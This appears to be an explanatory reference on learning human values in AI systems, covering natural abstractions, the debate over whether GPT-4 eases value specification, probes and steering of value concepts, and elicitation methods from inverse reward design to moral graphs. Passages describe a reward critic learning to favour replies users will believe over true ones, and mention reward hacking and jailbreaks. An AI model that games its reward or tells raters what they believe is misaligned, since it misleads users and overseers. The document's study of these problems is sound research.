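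Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, also gives a reason to expect that many human concepts have a simple counterpart inside trained machines. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he imagines a simulation of every molecule in a forest. The simulation contains all the information about the trees, but nothing in it marks which molecules make up a tree. Many neural networks trained only for prediction do have a marker for trees, often a single neuron or one direction in the network's internal space.

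Wentworth argues that most details of a tree make no difference to anything far away. Random movements of the air wipe out the effect of one molecule's exact position long before it reaches an observer across a field. He calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises the information that does matter at a distance. A network with limited capacity needs such summaries because it can't track every molecule. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind, including human minds and neural networks, therefore arrive at much the same concepts.

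Wentworth thinks that "human" is as natural a concept as "tree" and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

The step from trees to values is the weakest part of the argument. Love and laughter may be simple concepts only for a mind with the right brain circuits. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the things people value, such as friends and working laptops, are natural abstractions, whether or not values themselves are. If so, a machine could have all the right features and still have to learn how much weight people give each one. We also have a more direct reason to expect language models to represent love, since they are trained to predict what people write about it.

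### Alignment by default

Even if a simple representation of human values exists, developers can only train the system on a proxy for those values, such as ratings, which record what people approve of rather than what is good. Wentworth hopes that noise in the data might help. A system that can already represent human values could use that representation to predict the ratings fairly well. If the data are too noisy to reveal the raters' particular mistakes, learning those mistakes instead would not improve its predictions.

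Wentworth gave this a 10–20% chance of working if the representation exists. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it exists gives 7–14%, and his overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and maybe half that in the long term. The data have to be good enough to pick out human values, but not so good that they reveal how people produced the ratings. He accepts that there may be no data that meet both conditions.

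Suppose a rater checks a chatbot's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and approves the answers she believes. She is mistaken about five of the questions, and one time in ten she presses the wrong button at random. The rule "she approves true answers" predicts 86% of her ratings on average, and the rule "she approves answers she believes" predicts 90%. The two rules disagree only on the five questions she is mistaken about. If she presses the button she meant to on four of those five, the ratings favour the rule about her beliefs by 729 to 1, even with her random slips. A system trained on these ratings would keep to the truth only if the truth were much easier for it to use than her beliefs, or if she were almost never wrong during training.

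If alignment by default worked, Wentworth would consider it a best case, because the machine would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values and could help design its successors. He mainly worries that developers who try many objectives and keep the ones that seem to work will select systems that only look aligned, with no sure way to tell them from systems that are.

### The dispute over GPT-4

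The practical version of the objection came after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that GPT-4 made one part of the problem look easier than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had suggested. MIRI researchers, including Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had long warned that human values are complex and hard to specify. In a 2017 talk, Soares illustrated the difficulty with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett doesn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like this.

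Barnett's claim is about what he calls value identification, which means producing a function that people can consult to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A machine could understand values without providing such a function, because it could lie or say nothing. GPT-4 answers openly, and Barnett judged that its answers were approaching the reliability of an average person's. He expected that developers would be able to use a later model as an adequate "human value function". He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected advanced machines not to understand them.

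Soares had already given one reply in 2015, when he wrote that a system has to be built to pursue people's intentions as well as understand them. Similarly, people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't conclude that contraception is bad. Yudkowsky answered Barnett that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting a concept into the machine's preferences, and that this is harder because human values are complex and there is more to get right.

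Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a very short program could call a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves alignment. Barnett's defenders replied that the person would be too slow and would lack context, whereas a language model could be built into the machine and follow its reasoning as it plans.

That would remove the delay, but the machine would still be searching for plans that the language model rates highly. The robots that Tien and colleagues trained were also searching for highly rated behaviour, and they found some that their otherwise accurate reward models overrated. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement, and he may be right for a system that proposes ordinary plans. For a powerful planner, the function's score for the strangest plan the search can find matters more than its performance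 on ordinary questions.

Barnett's critics also need to explain how anyone would know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them, since it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. One participant accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but doubted that this would continue under much stronger optimisation. He said he would change his mind if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's guardrails) without extra filters on inputs or outputs.

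### What a learned critic comes to value

Suppose a chatbot has three separate parts. One proposes replies, another models the world and predicts how the user will respond, and a critic scores each proposed reply. Developers train the critic from scratch on human feedback, and the critic has access to the world model's internal numbers.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, it applies mainly to the world model. Trees and people leave patterns in the data that any good predictor has to capture. The critic is instead trained to predict reward. It can use the world model's concepts, but training pushes it towards whichever of them predict reward best.

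Honesty shows how this can go wrong. The world model probably represents how a reply differs from the truth, since this helps predict how users react, and probably also how it differs from what the user believes. The critic can use either about equally easily, but the second predicts the user's approval better. Whenever the user approves a reply without noticing that it is false, training weakens the critic's reliance on honesty. The critic therefore learns to value replies that the user will believe, even though the world model already had a feature for honesty.

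This argument can apply even if machines use human concepts, because "what the user believes" is one of them. But it does depend on how developers build the system. They usually start a reward model from a pretrained language model, which may favour human concepts, and much of a language model's behaviour comes from imitating human reasoning. Developers can also have a capable model score replies against written standards, which may let through fewer falsehoods than a hurried rater would.

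Experiments described earlier suggest that the problem can still arise with pretrained models. The reward model for odd-one-out puzzles learned a shortcut, and the add-on that Ferrao and colleagues trained relied more on style than on honesty, even though the underlying language models presumably represented the intended features.

### Learning values with human-like similarities

Human-like concepts might still make values easier to learn. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated each action from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities, and judged how similar pairs of actions were. The researchers obtained similarity scores for the same pairs from 16 embedding models and four GPT models. The more closely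 a model's similarity ranking of the pairs matched people's, the more human-like they considered it.

A simple learner then used one model's similarity scores to learn the human ratings. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions and received roughly the human rating as its reward. During this stage it could choose from only 25 of the 50 actions. It then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

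The learner expects similar actions to have similar ratings. In the simplest case, with two known actions rated y1 and y2, its prediction for a new action is

prediction = c · (y1 + y2) / (1 + s)

where c is the new action's similarity to each known action and s is the similarity between the two known ones. Suppose, with invented figures on a scale from −3 to 3, that people rate stealing money −3 and stealing a bicycle −2. With c at 0.6 and s at 0.5, the learner gives stealing a phone a rating of −2. If its value for c is 0.1 instead, the prediction rises to −0.3, so stealing a phone looks almost harmless. An equally large error in s, putting it at 0, gives −3. Errors in the similarity between known and new actions therefore do more damage, and this was also the pattern in the morality experiment.

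The table gives the correlation between how human-like a model's similarity scores were and how well the learner did. A bad action is one with a human rating below 50.

| Quality | Average rating while learning | Bad actions while learning | Average rating on new actions | Bad actions among new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
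| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

On new actions, learners with more human-like scores tended to make better choices for nine of the ten qualities. The exception was how difficult an action is, which Wynn and colleagues suspect varies too much from person to person. The evidence for safety during learning is weaker. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with more human-like scores took slightly more bad actions while learning, although their actions were rated higher on average.

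Two further experiments make it more plausible that the similarity scores caused the improvement. In the first, the learner did better as the researchers gradually shifted each embedding model's scores towards people's. In the second, the learner used similarities based only on the length of the descriptions, and took about 594 immoral actions in 1,000 steps, compared with 38 when it used people's similarity judgements. The length-based scores worked better when the reward was the length of the description, so human-like concepts help with human values but not with every task.

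The study is good evidence that a machine with human-like features needs less feedback to learn what people value. It mostly doesn't address the question of use. The learner received people's actual ratings as its reward, so a mistaken rater could not mislead it. It also couldn't search for strange actions that the ratings didn't cover, because it could only choose from a short list.

Wynn and colleagues also had nine chat models play the game directly. Most averaged less than one immoral action while learning, which left little room for improvement. The correlation between human-likeness and average reward was only 0.1. They report it as statistically significant, but a correlation that small could not be significant with nine models unless the test counted repeated runs of the same model separately. The result is therefore weak evidence about chat models in general.

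### Value concepts inside language models

More recent studies look for value concepts in the models' internal numbers. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied ten values, including curiosity, equality and courage, in six open models. For each value, the researchers fitted a probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers that estimates how strongly the value is present in a text. They trained the probes only on abstract descriptions and applied them to stories. One story about curiosity never uses the word but describes children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. In all six models, the probes gave higher scores to stories about their own value than to stories about the others. The probes did the same for the reasoning behind decisions.

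This is evidence of presence and, to some extent, location, since a simple calculation recovers the feature. However, GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, scored every word in them for relevance and wrote some of the stories, so the probes may match GPT-4o's use of the word "curiosity" better than people's. Zhang, Kang and colleagues also steered the models by pushing their internal numbers along the probes' directions, and this changed the models' decisions. The feature can therefore influence behaviour when amplified, but the test doesn't show how much it does so ordinarily.

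A stricter way to compare models with people is to look at how values relate to each other. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 20 values, each 18 degrees from the next. If a model's directions for these values followed the circle exactly, neighbouring values would have a cosine similarity of cos 18°, or about 0.95, and opposite values would have a cosine similarity of −1.

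Some of the methods tested extract a direction by averaging the difference in the model's internal numbers between answers that express a value and neutral ones. Others search for the direction that best steers the model to choose the answers that express the value. The table shows how closely the similarities matched the circle in one nine-billion-parameter model, before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A perfect match would score 1.

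| Source of the directions | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged differences between sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Averaged differences between internal numbers | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Optimised for behaviour (best of three methods) | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The averaged directions partly match the human pattern, while the optimised ones hardly match it at all. Both steered the model towards the chosen value about equally well. Steering with the averaged directions also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones, whereas the optimised directions affected other values less predictably.

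This bears only by analogy on whether a learned objective would use the features a model already has, because steering doesn't train an objective. A search for the right behaviour found directions that produced it without using most of the structure available in the model. Fitting a reward to people's approval is also a search for the right outputs, so it might leave structure unused in the same way. The lower scores after instruction tuning are also a reason not to assume that what pretraining provides will survive later training, although they don't show that the tuned models behave worse.

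Larger models in the same family matched the circle better, but general ability did not reliably predict the match across families. Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest open models, scored 0.38, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.41.

It is still largely an open question whether these features match the concepts of people in different cultures. Evidence from many countries supports Schwartz's theory, but Abootorabi and colleagues leave other languages and cultures to later work. Wynn and colleagues collected their ratings from English speakers in the United States. A model could represent one society's idea of fairness well and still be wrong about what someone from another society would call fair.

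Behaviour in different contexts is easier to measure. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scores 106 models on Schwartz's ten basic values, using about 31.8 million queries that put the same survey questions in different contexts. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares a model's answers to the same prompts with and without an instruction to prioritise a value. This comparison is useful because a model that can favour tradition when instructed must represent tradition in some way, but may give it little weight otherwise.

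A model's answers alone can't show which feature produced them, since a model whose objective is honesty will usually give the same reply as one whose objective is being believed. To test whether a reward model uses an honesty feature, researchers could disable that feature and see whether the scores change, much as Ferrao and colleagues did with their add-on. They would also need cases where the truth differs from what the user believes.

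## How proposals for eliciting human values deal with features

Someone has to think of honesty before anyone can check whether a reward model uses it as a feature. Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to reveal or state what they value. Proposals differ in where their features come from, who can correct those features, and what happens to a value that nobody mentioned.

A traveller drives to the same town every week, on either a coast road or a motorway. She cares about time, safety and scenery, but her navigation system records only times and positions. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 1 for each road.

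| | Speed | Safety | Scenery | Total with every weight at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Motorway | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

She takes the coast road.

### Inferring values from her routes

If speed is the learner's only feature, the weight that best fits her repeated choice of the slower road is negative. The learner therefore infers that she likes long drives, much as the robot inferred that its owner liked tilted coffee. Position fits her choices better, because a reward attached to the coordinates of the coast road predicts every trip she makes. But when she goes on holiday in the mountains, all the coordinates are new, and the learned reward can't predict which roads she would like there.

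A designer could combine the records with a map that shows accident rates and sea views. Whoever decides what to record chooses the features, and the traveller has no direct way to correct them. If she takes the motorway one week because the coast road is icy, a learner without weather data either attributes the effect of the ice to a feature it does have or treats the trip as noise.

### The right features are not enough

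Suppose the designer adds safety and scenery, so that the learner has exactly the traveller's features. Suppose it also has a full description of what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this still doesn't determine what she wants without an assumption about how rational she is.

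They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes. If π is her policy, a pair fits her behaviour when

p(R) = π

According to the theorem, for any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π when given that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. The next table lists three pairs of planner and reward function that fit the traveller.

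| How she decides | Weights on speed, safety and scenery | Coast road | Motorway | What a machine maximising these weights would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the road with the highest score | 1, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | Coast road |
| Takes the road with the lowest score | −1, −1, −1 | −2.0 | −1.7 | Motorway |
| Takes the coast road whatever the scores | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three use the right features and predict that she takes the coast road. The first two would predict the same choices however many roads we added, because reversing both every weight and how she chooses leaves her choice unchanged. But a machine that acted on the second would work against her on every trip.

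Other kinds of ambiguity are easier to deal with. If a person always acts optimally, watching her in a wide enough range of environments can narrow her reward down to harmless differences, such as doubling every weight. The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even with complete knowledge of her behaviour. They combine it with an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

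Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not identify what she wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so the pair can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The pair in the last row adds little to such a description except that she wants nothing, so it is close to the minimum length. A realistic account has to separate her wants from her biases, which they argue takes a longer program. The pair in the second row is about as simple as the one in the first, because reversing both parts takes only a couple of minus signs.

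The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the theorem because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic account has the shortest code, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to "reasonable" languages. What makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question.

Nobody believes that the traveller always picks the road she likes least, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share assumptions about how wants lead to actions. A learner needs some of these assumptions too, and it cannot get them from observation alone. The standard assumption, that people are more likely to choose better options, rules out the last two rows. It can still mislead the learner if the traveller's errors are systematic, like Alice's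 mistake about the bakery. Some researchers have inferred preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, but they had to decide beforehand which biases to look for.

A machine that only copies the traveller doesn't need to choose between the rows, since they all predict the same trips. *What is ambitious value learning?* notes that imitation can at best match human performance. Ambitious value learning aims for a utility function that lets a machine do better by people's standards than they could themselves. This requires distinguishing what the traveller wants from her mistakes.

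### Treating a stated objective as evidence

The traveller could tell the system what she wants. Suppose she lives in a flat, well-lit city and tells it to get her to her destination as fast as possible. When she later travels in the mountains, a system that takes this literally will send her over an unlit pass to save a few minutes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written objective as a proxy and try to infer the intended one. The method needs the proxy, the environment the designer had in mind and a set of possible true objectives. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), it assumes that a designer is likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true objective in that environment. Bayes' rule then gives

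P(true objective | proxy, environment) ∝ P(proxy | true objective, environment) · P(true objective)

Her instruction, "as fast as possible", worked well in the city whatever she thinks of mountain passes, so it is no evidence of how she feels about them. Suppose the system considers three attitudes equally likely. The table gives the travel time for each route in minutes, with minutes added or subtracted to reflect her feelings about the pass (the figures are invented).

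| Her attitude to the pass | Over the pass | Through the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind it | 45 | 60 |
| Enjoys it as much as saving 20 minutes | 25 | 60 |
| Dislikes it as much as losing 40 minutes | 85 | 60 |

The pass averages about 52 minutes, so a system that minimises the average would still choose it. To stay in the valley, the system also has to be cautious, for example by comparing the worst cases, which are 85 minutes for the pass and 60 for the valley. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot find situations where its estimates of the reward vary a lot and plan to avoid them. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this reduced reward hacking, in which a machine exploits flaws in its written reward, in their experiments.

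The traveller doesn't have to mention the pass, but the system must be able to represent it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* points out that the possible true objectives can differ from those a designer might write, so they can include features she left out, but somebody still has to supply those features. If the only features were times and positions, every road outside the city would be equally uncertain, and the system might avoid a beautiful coast road for the same reason it avoids a dangerous pass. Caution also offers little guidance when every available route is unfamiliar.

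The system can ask her about the situations where it is most uncertain, which the survey describes as the next step in the procedure. She can also state a separate objective for each place, as *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes. For the city she might write "fastest", for the mountains "fastest without unlit passes", and for the coast "stay by the sea if it adds less than half an hour". Each is easier to write than one rule that works everywhere. The system multiplies the evidence together:

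P(true | proxies 1 to N) ∝ P(true) · P(proxy 1 | true, place 1) · ... · P(proxy N | true, place N)

This multiplication is valid only if she writes each objective independently, guided by what she wants and the place it is for. If she copies the city objective and changes a word or two, the system will count the same oversight several times.

### What a value means and how much it weighs

A navigation company could also separate what its customers share from what is personal. People may largely agree on which of two roads is safer and still disagree about how much time safety is worth. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn the two separately. What they call a grounding gives each route a number for how well it serves each value. A person's value system then combines the numbers:

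score of a route for person j = wj1·A1(route) + ... + wjm·Am(route)

This is the weighted sum from the beginning of this reference. Each A is a feature named after a value, and everyone shares these features but each person has their own weights. The features here are built from simpler ones. The safety of a road, for instance, might depend on lighting, bends and traffic.

The paper compares a congested route through a city with a slightly slower highway. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so she takes the highway although it does worse on the value she weights more. The meaning of "twice" depends on the units. If we measured fuel in larger units that halved the sustainability scores, the totals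 would become −4.6 and −4.8, and she would take the city route with the same weights.

The procedure starts from an existing list of values. Experts compare pairs of routes on one value at a time and say how much better one is, because a driver's trade-offs depend on the size of the differences as well as the ranking. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula to express each difference as a number between 0 and 1. For example, if the coast road scores 0.8 for safety and the motorway scores 0.6, the coast road gets 0.55 against the motorway. Finally, inverse reinforcement learning uses each person's choice of routes to estimate how much weight they give each value.

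They tested this in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter balances professionalism (good practice, such as preparing equipment before acting) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). The learned groundings ranked more than 98% of test pairs correctly, and the learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones.

The second simulation used part of Shanghai's road network and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned groundings ranked every test pair correctly, but the method did not always recover the weights.

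| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

In the top row, the learner gave sustainability a weight of almost 15% for a simulated driver who did not care about it at all. Roads where cars use less fuel also tend to be faster, so the learner can shift some weight between speed and sustainability without changing the routes it predicts. The learned weights led to the same choices as the true ones, apart from ties, but they would mislead on a new road that was fast and used a lot of fuel. Our traveller could have the same problem if the scenic roads near her home are also the safe ones.

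The method was tested under favourable conditions. In the road simulation, each value was one of the three numbers that the learner received as input, so it did not have to discover any features. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues estimated the weights from the simulated agents' complete policies, whereas a real system would have only a sample of trips. They also assume that people in a society understand each value in much the same way, and accept that this may not hold in a multicultural society. Even within one workplace, some people might take fairness to mean an equal share of the work, and others a balance of give and take.

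The main advantage is that different people can correct different parts. If the learned idea of safety ignores ice, road-safety experts can provide new comparisons without changing anyone's weights. If the system overestimates how much the traveller cares about speed, it can change her weight on speed without changing anyone else's. But the method doesn't find values missing from the original list. If scenery isn't on the list, the learner will attribute her fondness for the coast road to the values that are.

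### Asking people in their own words

A language model could ask the traveller why she took the coast road. If she answers "for the view", she names a feature that no amount of data on times and positions would have included. In open-ended questioning, the model learns what decision it has to help with, asks about it, follows up on the answers, and uses the conversation to judge new cases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick" meaning of human values. For example, the traveller might prefer the coast road because she loves the sea, hates lorries or wants time to think, and a few questions could distinguish between these reasons.

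Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a prototype app in which a person enters a choice she is facing. The app determines whether the choice is hard, takes her through the values at stake and asks what she might commit to.

Asking people questions can also miss features they care about. The traveller may never mention safety because every road she knows is safe. Soares's worry about a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns is less pressing for a language model, which is trained on a lot of text about why people choose one road over another. It can ask about typical concerns, but an unusual one may emerge only if she brings it up. Her stated reason may also be wrong, as people's explanations of their own choices often are. Even after she mentions the view, the system still needs a way to tell which unfamiliar roads have one.

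The moral graph of Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman records what people pay attention to when they choose. A chatbot interviews a participant about a situation and helps her describe what she pays attention to when she chooses well. Other participants then judge whether someone who moved from one description to another would be acting more wisely in that situation. These judgements form the graph's links. The traveller might contribute "whether the drive gives me a chance to notice the landscape", and another driver "whether my passengers arrive rested". People might judge the second wiser for a parent driving tired children home.

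Participants supply the graph's features, and later participants can correct them by adding better ones. Each feature also comes with the situations in which it matters. But a link doesn't specify how many extra minutes a rested passenger is worth, so a route planner would still need weights. The graph also omits any consideration that no participant raises.

Agreement among participants might not justify imposing their answer on everyone else. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about a moral question, none of these methods provides enough evidence that a controversial answer is right, or gives a machine enough political legitimacy to answer that way. This objection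 matters more for a question such as abortion than for a choice of road.

### Constitutions and rubrics

A constitution is a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. A model can use it to criticise and revise answers, or to choose between them, and the results become training data. A rubric covers only a certain kind of question. It lists what a good answer should contain, often with points for each item, and a model adds up the points to produce a reward.

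A rubric for travel advice might give three points for an accurate driving time, three for warning of hazards and one for saying where to find fuel. An answer that recommends the motorway and covers all three gets seven points, and so does one that also says the coast road takes 20 minutes longer and has a sea view. If answers have to be short, training will favour leaving out the view to make room for something that earns points. The rubric is then an incomplete proxy of the kind that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study.

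A constitution could avoid this gap by telling the model to care about what makes a journey worthwhile for the traveler. That covers scenery without naming it, but the model then has to decide what the phrase includes. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, notes that guidelines for AI too often describe values vaguely. Developers then have to interpret them, and can do so inconsistently across contexts. The review defines value alignment as an ongoing process of expressing abstract values in different contexts, rather than something a developer can finish before release.

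Anyone reading a detailed rubric can notice that it omits a feature such as scenery. A general principle may lead a model to take scenery into account, but a reader can't tell from the text whether it will. Adding more specific rules to a rubric would not solve the problem of missing features either. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can list all the possible uses and outputs of a general-purpose model.

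A language model can write a separate rubric for each question, which makes omissions less likely than with one fixed list. As with Crome, the criteria for a good answer then depend on the model's estimate of what people care about. Users can correct that estimate only if the developer lets them see and edit the rubric.

### Predicting values that nobody mentioned

People often know what strangers value without asking. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Emmanuel Macron's cousin. De Font-Reaulx has never met the cousin but is highly confident that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. De Font-Reaulx can infer this without knowing how the cousin has behaved towards scorpions, because a scorpion threatens the cousin's health and there is good reason to think he values his health.

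De Font-Reaulx uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of predicting values that a person has never shown. Statistics from other people sometimes help, as when a music service recommends a band its listener has never heard. They help less in very personal circumstances and can't help with unprecedented outcomes. His solution is to model how values depend on each other. For example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. Someone who knows that she dislikes flu and believes in vaccines can predict this, even if nobody has ever asked her about vaccination.

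He gives a formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x1) + ... + Impact(o, xn)

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth to the person for its own sake. Each x is something it might affect, and the impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of x, judged by her own beliefs:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)·P(x | o) + V(not x)·P(not x | o)] − [V(x)·P(x | not o) + V(not x)·P(not x | not o)]

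Suppose the traveller has never said anything about falling rocks. She regards an injury as equivalent to losing 1,000 minutes, and thinks the chance of one is 2% on a road beneath an unstable cliff and 0.1% on other roads. The impact of the cliff is −20 − (−1) = −19 minutes, so the system can predict that she would drive up to 19 minutes longer to avoid it, other things being equal. It can do this without listing "falling rocks" among her values, provided that its model of the world connects rocks with injuries.

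A plain utility function can represent that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values being vaccinated because it helps her avoid flu. According to de Font-Reaulx, a standard learner that observes her getting the injection may infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself, and then has no basis for inferring that she wants to avoid flu. Marklund and colleagues show that confusing means with ends in this way can be disastrous.

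The method cannot predict basic values. If the traveller enjoys the sea view for its own sake, the view belongs in r, and information about her attitudes to time and injury would not reveal it. De Font-Reaulx rejects the common view that human values are irreducibly complex, and cites neuroscience in which the brain appears to calculate expected value in a common currency. That evidence supports the claim that people derive some values from others, but it doesn't show that they value only a few things for their own sake. The method leaves fewer values to elicit, but someone still has to find the basic ones.

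Predictions also reflect the person's mistakes. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a man who values smoking because he wrongly believes it hardly affects his health. The proposed model can represent both what the man wants now and what he would want if he knew the facts, but De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of them a machine should serve.

### When the answer does not exist yet

All the procedures so far try to find out something already true of the traveller. Suppose she is moving house and can choose between a village on the coast road and a town by the motorway. She knows both places well and judges neither to be better overall. If they were equally good, slightly lower rent in the town would make her prefer it, but it doesn't.

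In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang calls this a hard choice. The options are comparable, but none is better and they are not equally good, so she calls them "on a par". A weighted sum cannot represent this relation, since one total must be higher than, lower than or equal to the other. A designer could give the system a range of weights and let it report a tie when different weights rank the options differently. Chang would object that this treats the choice as a case of uncertainty or vagueness. She thinks flipping a coin is permissible in those cases, but that the way the options compare in a hard choice never justifies it.

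On her account, people can resolve a hard choice by committing to something about one option. By committing to life by the sea, the traveller gives herself a new reason to choose the village. She can also drift into one of the homes without committing to anything. If this account is right, an interview held before she committed could not have produced a complete list of her reasons, because some of them did not exist yet.

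The list of features in this example could still have been complete, because she already cared about the sea and her commitment changed how much it counted. Chang's view is therefore a stronger objection to learning fixed weights than to learning features, although someone who takes up a new cause might start to care about things that no earlier list contained.

The Oxford project applies the idea to recruitment. When two candidates are on a par, the system alerts the hiring committee, which decides what matters most in this case. Its decision settles who gets the job and changes how the algorithm ranks later candidates. The project lasts one year and uses deliberately simple models, so it can show how such a system might work but not how well it would perform in real recruitment.

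Developers have to build a machine that can recognise these cases. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that agents designed to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. Asking a human is also not enough in many settings where agents have to decide. For instance, a car that meets an unexpected roadblock may have to choose a road before its passenger has time to think.

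A sceptic could say that the traveller discovers what she wanted all along, and her later behaviour would look much the same either way. The dispute matters when a system could make the choice for her. If she is only discovering her preference, a good enough prediction might spare her the effort. If she is partly creating it, the system should leave the decision to her and update her weights afterwards. A designer who is unsure which is true can have the system ask her about large decisions and predict her answers to small ones.

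The table applies the three opening questions to each proposal.

| Proposal | Where its features come from | Who can correct them | What happens to a value nobody mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from behaviour | Whatever the records contain | The designer | The learner attributes its effects to recorded features or to noise |
| Inverse reward design | The designer's set of possible objectives | The designer, and the user by answering questions or stating more objectives | The system is cautious if it can represent the value, and otherwise ignores it |
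| Value-system learning | A list of values drawn up beforehand, with meanings learned from experts' comparisons | Experts correct the meanings, and each person's choices correct her weights | Other values on the list absorb its effects |
| Open-ended questioning | The user's answers and the model's questions | The user | It stays out unless a question or answer brings it up |
| Moral graph | Participants' accounts of what they attend to | Later participants | It stays out until a participant raises it |
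| Constitutions and rubrics | The developer, or a model that writes the rubric | Whoever can edit the text | A rubric gives it no points, and a general principle may cover it |
| Prediction from other values | Known values and a model of what affects them | The user, by correcting a basic value or a belief | The system can predict it if it serves a known value, but not if she values it for its own sake |
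| Flagging hard choices | Criteria set by people and revised through their commitments | The people making the choice | It can enter when they decide what matters |
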